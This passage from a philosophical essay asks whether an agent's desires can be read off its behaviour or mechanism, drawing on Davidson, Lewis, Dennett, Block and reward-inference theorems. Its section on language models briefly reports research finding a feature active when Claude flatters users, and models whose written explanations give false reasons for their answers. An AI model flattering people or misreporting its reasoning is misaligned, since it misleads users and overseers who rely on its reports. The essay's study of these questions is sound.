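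Biechy and colleagues then let the observer make a machine fail several times in a row. An unbiased player loses faith in it and moves on. But a player with confirmation bias discounts results that disappoint her, especially if she was confident, so she keeps going back to it. In simulations, 16 forced failures distinguished the two kinds of player almost completely. If the observer couldn't make them play a particular machine, it took 27 rounds. The bias in that test was extreme. By the simulations' formula, a biased player who expected to win five times in six would at first notice only about 3 in every 10,000 losses. The method also worked for weaker biases, except the weakest.

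Forced failures cannot reveal every bias. Suppose a player always recognises a loss but misses half her wins, so that a machine paying 80 per cent of the time seems to her to pay 40 per cent of the time. When the observer makes the machine fail, the player sees what an unbiased player at a 40 per cent machine would see. Biechy and colleagues proved that no series of forced failures can distinguish the two players. They have not tested the method on people, and they warn that 16 failures in a row would probably make a real user give up.

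A real player might also keep returning to a failing machine because she likes its lights. The test reveals a bias only if the observer has assumed that she wants to win and has decided which biases she might have. More elaborate experiments would only show him more of her policy, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem even her whole policy is not enough to determine what she wants.

### Block's machine

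Evidence about what happens inside an agent is different, because two agents can have the same policy but different mechanisms. The American philosopher Ned Block used this possibility in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue that behaviour alone doesn't show whether something is intelligent. In his thought experiment, programmers list every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. A machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way as the current one and types its next line. If someone asks what it would like for dinner, it may reply that it wants soup because it has been cold all day.

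Nobody could build the machine, because a text of only 1,000 characters, drawn from 30 symbols, could take about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ forms, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But Block's argument depends only on the machine being possible. The machine could sound as sensible as any person, yet all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. An interpreter who judged by the conversation would ascribe to it a desire for soup that it doesn't have.

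Davidson's remarks about Turing's computer suggest a reply. He thought that Turing's interrogator needed to see more of the object's surroundings, not its insides. The machine's use of "soup" is connected with soup only through its programmers, as the interpreter would discover if he could watch how it behaved around soup. But Block's programmers could also have given the machine a camera and arms, and listed a suitable movement for every series of images. Davidson could then appeal to the machine's past. In *Representation and Interpretation* (1990), he held that nothing can think about soup or squid unless the thought traces back to real examples. He also imagined lightning striking a rotten log in a swamp and by chance producing an exact physical copy of himself. The copy would seem to recognise his friends and speak English, but Davidson denied that it would have any thoughts, because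 it would have no history.

This reply implies that the copy doesn't want dinner even when it walks to Davidson's house and asks for some, which most people would find hard to believe. Davidson also has to accept that two creatures could be alike in every cell and in all their present behaviour while only one of them had desires.

An interpreter can answer Block more easily by admitting that mechanisms matter, as Davidson did when he held that a desire must help cause the action it explains. In Block's machine, each reply has its own entry on the list, so no single state produces both the request for soup and a later complaint that there isn't any. Evidence about mechanisms can refute a more ordinary attribution in the same way. If a neuroscientist found that the weather forecast had no effect on the processes that made the woman pick up her umbrella, the observer would have good reason to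 think she did so out of habit.

### What a mechanism leaves open

Lewis allowed Karl's interpreter to use all the physical facts about Karl, including the state of his brain. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts this with Davidson's project, which in effect starts from behaviour alone. Lewis thought the interpreter also needed the constraints on what Karl could reasonably believe and want, because she could not read his desires directly off the physical facts. The facts about Karl's brain gave her more evidence to apply those constraints to.

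Davidson argued that even a complete account of a creature's mechanism would not reveal its thoughts. An engineer who copied a person molecule by molecule could know everything about the copy's physics and biology and have no idea what it was thinking. A computer program would not reveal thoughts either, because its rules for manipulating symbols do not specify what the symbols stand for. A computer may store the fact that a certain flight leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays, but Davidson denied that it knows this, because it doesn't know what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. He also denied that a chess program wants to win, because wanting to win requires other desires that compete with it and some idea of what winning is in general. In both cases, he wrote, we can say that the information or aim is represented in the system, but not that the system has it. He saw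 no reason in principle why a computer with enough other attitudes and the right history could not have desires.

Davidson used an example to explain why more physical detail would not help. Someone counting sheep to fall asleep notices that a few goats have joined the line. He is too drowsy to remember the words "sheep" and "goat", but he can still identify the goats as animals 3, 9, 10 and 11. The list is accurate, but he can't use it to state that goats have horns, because it covers only the animals he has already counted. Similarly, a neuroscientist might identify every brain event that was in fact a desire without having a physical description of what makes something a desire. Davidson thought that what makes something a desire depends partly on the standard of rationality, which physics lacks.

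Davidson's argument depends on his view that attitudes are essentially rational, which his critics reject. Armstrong reached a similar conclusion without that assumption in *Learning human preferences*. He distinguished seeing an agent's internal workings from seeing them with labels that identify which parts are beliefs and which are preferences. The theorem about policies does not cover an observer who can see inside the agent, but someone still has to justify the labels.

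A chess program shows why this is difficult. Suppose it gives each position a number between 0 and 1 and always moves to the position with the highest number. An engineer who finds 0.7 next to a position could read it as the program's belief that it has a 70 per cent chance of winning from there, or as the strength of its desire to reach that position. If she already knows that the program's goal is to win, she will prefer to call the number a belief. She could not decide between the two readings by inspecting the circuits more closely, because the same number plays both roles.

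Evidence about mechanisms is still useful. If the engineer finds nothing in the program that favours losing positions and no process that reverses its choices, she can rule out that it is trying to lose and failing. But she has to assume that a goal is something a system's processes tend to bring about. This assumption is a modest form of charity, and it doesn't specify which goals are sensible.

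### Language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, allow a practical test of these ideas because engineers can inspect every number inside them. Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build a "thought logging" system that would record a model's goals, judgements and probabilities as they change. He expects this to take decades.

Researchers have made more progress with states that resemble beliefs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They trained separate programs, called probes, to predict what was on each square from the model's internal activity. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), report that the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. When Li's team changed the activity to match a white piece on a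 square instead of a black one, the model produced moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the model was using a representation of the game.

Li's team needed to know the actual state of the board to train the probes. Chalmers points out that it is not obvious how to train probes for goals without independent information about what the goals are. Anthropic researchers found an internal feature that becomes active when their model Claude flatters a user, but Chalmers notes that flattery may be a habit rather than a goal. Researchers also cannot simply rely on what a model writes about its reasoning. A 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues suggests that these explanations often give false reasons for the model's answers.

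Chalmers connects goals to behaviour through the principle that, roughly, a system desires something when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. He thinks this principle is plausibly part of what belief and desire are. So although he prefers to start from mechanisms, he keeps the part of charity that requires an agent to act on its desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein also find the evidence incomplete on that principle. They argue that language models represent the world, but that having desires also requires stable dispositions to act. If a chatbot represented both sides of a dispute in detail but favoured whichever side the user's wording suggested, it would be hard to say that it wanted either side to win. Goldstein and Levinstein found language models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

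The case is stronger for programs that use a language model to carry out plans. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simulated town, Smallville, where the characters' goals and memories are stored as English sentences. One character, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do, and changed its plans to suit them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such a program has desires on views like Davidson's and Dennett's. However, Davidson also requires a history of contact with real things, which would exclude a character that had met only descriptions of parties.

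Here the engineers have already labelled the goal in plain English, as Armstrong's observer would wish. But the label is credible because it makes sense of the character's behaviour. If the program had stored the sentence about the party and never used it in planning, nobody would have reason to think the character wanted a party.

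## Whether the remaining choice between interpretations has a right answer

An observer who has watched the woman for years, listened to her and studied her brain may still have two accounts of the evening she ate the cake. In the first, she wanted to stay healthy and gave in to temptation. In the second, she thought the cake was worth the risk, and she said she regretted it because her friends always say such things. Suppose the two accounts are equally charitable and both fit everything anyone could find out.

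We may not know which account is true, just as we don't know how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head when he died. Or her desire may be indeterminate, like the desire of Dennett's customer, who asked for baked beans but wanted no particular number of them.

### Quine and Lewis on what could settle it

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine thought that translation was indeterminate in this sense, not that meanings were hard to discover. He held that there are facts about a subject only if physical facts settle them. Once physicists know the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a room, for example, they have nothing more to learn about its temperature. For translation, he thought the relevant physical facts were a speaker's dispositions to assent and dissent, which fit both "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit-part". If everything the woman is disposed to do fits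 both accounts of the cake, the same reasoning implies that neither is the true one.

This reasoning needs two premises, which Rawling separates in discussing Davidson's version. The first is that many interpretations account for the behaviour, and the second is that there is no more to an attitude than behaviour can reveal. Someone who accepts only the first should conclude that we don't know which interpretation is right.

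Lewis agreed with Quine that nothing beyond the physical facts could settle which interpretation was right, and assumed that two physically identical men could not differ in what they wanted. He expected the physical facts, together with his constraints, to leave little undetermined. He granted that there may be several ways to divide a language into meaningful parts, and that when no interpretation satisfies all the constraints perfectly, several compromises may be equally good. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could attribute different desires to Karl and both satisfy every constraint perfectly. If someone proved that this could happen, he would conclude that philosophers had not yet found all the constraints.

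Lewis called this a "Credo", and it is more a policy than an argument, though a sensible one as long as people do not invent constraints just to break ties. Lewis's own constraints come from common sense, which is unlikely to settle whether a slice of cake was a lapse. Neither account of the woman is a perfect solution anyway. The first fits the rationalization principle poorly because she acts against her own judgement, and the second fits the principle of truthfulness poorly because she says something insincere. So even Lewis could accept that her desire is indeterminate.

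A realist like Fodor thinks desires are real states inside the head, so at most one of the two accounts of the cake is correct. If a neuroscientist could find the state, the observer did not yet have all the evidence. But a realist might say that even someone who knew every physical fact could be unable to tell which account is correct, which contradicts what Quine and Lewis assumed. One argument for their assumption is that an interpreter with all the physical facts could use the theorems of decision theory to work out what an agent believes and wants. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson dispute that argument. Even if they are right, the realist still has to explain what makes one account true when the physical facts do not.

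### Celsius and Fahrenheit

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) quotes a lecture in which Davidson compared rival interpretations to temperature scales. Air at 32°F is also at 0°C, and nobody concludes from the different numbers that temperature is unreal. Davidson thought that one person's sentences could likewise capture another's thoughts in several equally correct ways. He had made the same point about values. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent how much someone values three options, then −17, −2 and 13 represent it just as well. Multiplying the original numbers by 15 and subtracting 32 gives the new ones, and the middle option is halfway between the others on both scales.

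The comparison with temperature scales may fit some kinds of indeterminacy better than others. *On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy* (1995) distinguishes indeterminacy about what words refer to from indeterminacy about whether sentences are true. Quine's two translators disagree about what "gavagai" refers to but agree about when it is true to say it. The speaker who called emeralds "blue" is a more serious case, because what she said is true on one interpretation and false on the other, and a difference in temperature scales never produces that kind of disagreement.

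### Ella and her two interpreters

Dennett also accepted indeterminacy, but he thought Davidson's analogy was flawed. He began with a picture made of 900 black and white dots, which takes 900 bits to describe dot by dot. If the dots form regular black and white bars except for nine misprints, someone could describe the bars briefly and then list the misprints. Picking out one dot from 900 takes about 10 bits, so the list would take about 90 bits, and the whole description would take far fewer than 900. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. A description that leaves out the misprints is shorter still, and often good enough.

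Dennett thought that beliefs and desires describe a pattern of this kind in what people do, and that two interpreters might find different patterns in the same person. In his example, Brown and Jones interpret a woman, Ella, and bet on what she will do. Suppose they bet on 100 of her decisions. They make the same prediction about 80 and are right about 72 of those. They disagree about the other 20, and each is right about 10, so both make 82 correct predictions. If nothing shows in advance who will be right when they disagree, neither can improve his account by learning from the other's successes.

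Some disagreements may be grave, as when Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she will not. Dennett held that even if she does, Brown's interpretation is not necessarily better. Jones can treat his failure as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. In Ella's last moments, the evidence would come to favour Brown, but warning signs tend to appear just before any prediction fails, including Brown's.

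Dennett thought some interpretations were indefensible. If Jones could defend his only by claiming that Ella thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil, he should give it up. But two good interpretations could survive such tests, and no deeper fact would make one of them correct. The choice would depend on what the interpreter found useful. Dennett thought Davidson could accept this, provided he stopped treating indeterminacy as trivial. Indeterminacy matters because Brown's and Jones's interpretations can lead them to bet against each other, whereas switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes a forecast of whether a pond will freeze.

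The example shows that rival interpretations can differ in more than notation, but not that they ever do so permanently. Each interpreter is wrong 18 times in 100, so a third interpreter might do better than both. Dennett had written in *True Believers* that radically different but equally good interpretations of a human being were a negligible possibility in practice. He cited McCarthy's comparison with codes. The coded word "ulyhu" becomes "river" if we move each letter back three places in the alphabet, and "arena" if we move each forward six, but we would be very unlikely to find two readings of a whole coded page. Similarly, the more we know about a person, the less likely it is that two unrelated interpretations will both fit.

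### Bennett's criticism

Dennett had described Jonathan Bennett as thinking that the content of beliefs and desires could always be highly determinate. Bennett denied this in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993). He called Dennett's case for some indeterminacy "unanswerable", and agreed that when no evidence settles which of two things an animal believes, there is no hidden truth about it. He said he did not know how much indeterminacy there was.

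Bennett objected to Dennett's reasons. Dennett assumed that anyone who rejected Quine's thesis about translation must think that thoughts are determinate. Bennett replied that meanings can be more determinate than thoughts, because sentences, unlike thoughts, have separately meaningful parts. Dennett also argued that animals owe their purposes to natural selection, and "hence" that their purposes are open to interpretation. Bennett was right to question the "hence", because a purpose can come from somewhere else and still be definite. For example, if a man buys milk because his wife told him to, his aim is no less definite than hers.

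Bennett also thought that interpreters could be more disciplined than Dennett suggested. Suppose an animal snaps up flies, but sometimes also a fly-sized piece of bark blowing past. It may want flies and mistake the bark for one, or it may want anything small and dark and make no mistake. Dennett would ask why evolution favoured the snapping, whereas Bennett would look at what else the animal does. If it catches flies in several other ways but passes up every other chance to eat bark, it wants flies, and snapping at the bark was an error. If it never meets flies or bark at any other time, there may be no right answer about what it wants, but that would affect only one small part of its behaviour.

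The same method would help with the cake. If the woman crosses the road to avoid bakeries and asks friends not to bring cake, that supports the view that she gave in to temptation. Dennett's discussion of Ella suggests he could reply that such evidence can refute particular interpretations but may still leave more than one. Bennett accepted that too, so he and Dennett disagreed less about whether desires can be indeterminate than about how to argue that they can.

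### Three tests of the temperature analogy

Reward functions allow a more exact test of Davidson's analogy, because we can calculate where two of them agree and where they differ.

Rescaled utilities pass the test. A rise from 0 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice as large as a rise from 20 to 30, and this is still true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 36 and 18 degrees. Multiplying all of someone's utilities by 15 and subtracting 32 likewise preserves the ratios between the gaps. On either scale, she will choose the same gambles, and anyone who wants to help her will do the same things. The analogy is less exact when we compare two people, because we can carry one thermometer from room to room but have no similar instrument for desires.

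Shaped rewards differ in more than notation. On the original rewards for the choir member, she enjoys singing. On the rewritten ones, she dislikes rehearsals and stays only because she dreads leaving. Suppose that what she dreads is the act of leaving, and that the choir may disband for good. With a discount factor of 0.9, her prospects as a member are as follows:

| What happens | Original rewards | Rewritten rewards |
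|---|---|---|
| She stays for good | 5 | −5 |
| She leaves for good | 0 | −10 |
| The choir disbands | 0 | 0 |

Staying is better than leaving by 5 in both columns, so her choices so far do not favour either. But if the choir disbanded, she would lose 5 on the original rewards and gain 5 on the rewritten ones. A secret ballot on whether to disband could therefore reveal which rewards are correct, assuming, as before, that she would act on her preferences. The two sets of rewards differ in substance, unlike two scales for measuring the same temperature. An observer who has never seen her vote does not know which set describes what she wants. Even Quine could agree that there is a fact here, since how she would vote is one of her dispositions.

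Reversing the sign of both the rewards and the planner leaves every predicted act unchanged, including every vote. Whether the reversed account differs from the original only in notation depends on what the numbers mean. In 1742, Anders Celsius put boiling water at 0 degrees and freezing water at 100, but his scale measured the same temperatures as today's. Similarly, if high numbers on the reversed account stand for what is bad for the woman, it is the original account in another notation. But if high numbers stand for what is good for her on both accounts, they differ in more than notation, because one implies that a friend should hide the cake and the other that he should serve it.

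Putting a thermometer in ice shows which way its scale runs. The equivalent check for desires is to see what a person tends to pursue, but this works only if people tend to pursue what they want, and more evidence cannot replace that assumption. McCarthy's point about codes concerned unrelated readings. Here, a simple rule converts one account into the other, so any record of behaviour that fits one also fits the other.

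If we accept the assumption as part of what "desire" means, as Davidson and Lewis did, the fully reversed account is false. But we can still get from one account of the woman's evening to the other by reversing only her desire about the cake and adjusting the planner to match. Both accounts are charitable, yet they imply different answers to whether a friend should hide the cake. Dennett described a similar case, in which two people agree about everything a machine will do but disagree about which of its actions are errors. He held that there was no answer to which of them was right. That is easier to accept about a machine than about a woman whose friend wants to know whether he is helping her, but this difficulty is not evidence that there is an answer.

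### The theorem on each view

Armstrong and Mindermann write as if the woman has one true reward function, and they define a helper's regret relative to it. This suits the realist, for whom regret measures something she really loses and the theorem shows that her behaviour alone cannot reveal how much. Armstrong later moved closer to Quine when he denied that having certain preferences is a fact about the world. The proof still holds, because it concerns only which pairs of planners and rewards produce her policy. But if no reward function is the true one, there is no single amount she loses. The bound on regret then means only that, whatever the helper does, he does badly on some account that fits her behaviour.

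Davidson could accept the theorem and deny that most of the decompositions describe desires at all. He would take it to show what happens when an observer tries to interpret someone without charity. Lewis would see it as further proof that an interpretation must do more than fit behaviour, which he had shown in another way with the perverse Karl.

The theorem causes more trouble for Dennett's account of real patterns. If a short program can produce the woman's policy, a few more instructions are enough to produce the greedy account, on which she wants whatever she does. That account is therefore also much shorter than a full list of her actions, so it passes Dennett's test. He could reply that its rewards are redundant, because the policy alone predicts her actions just as well. But the sign-reversed account's predictions depend on its rewards as much as the sensible account's do. To reject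 the sign-reversed account, Dennett has to rely on his rule that agents generally want what they ought to want.
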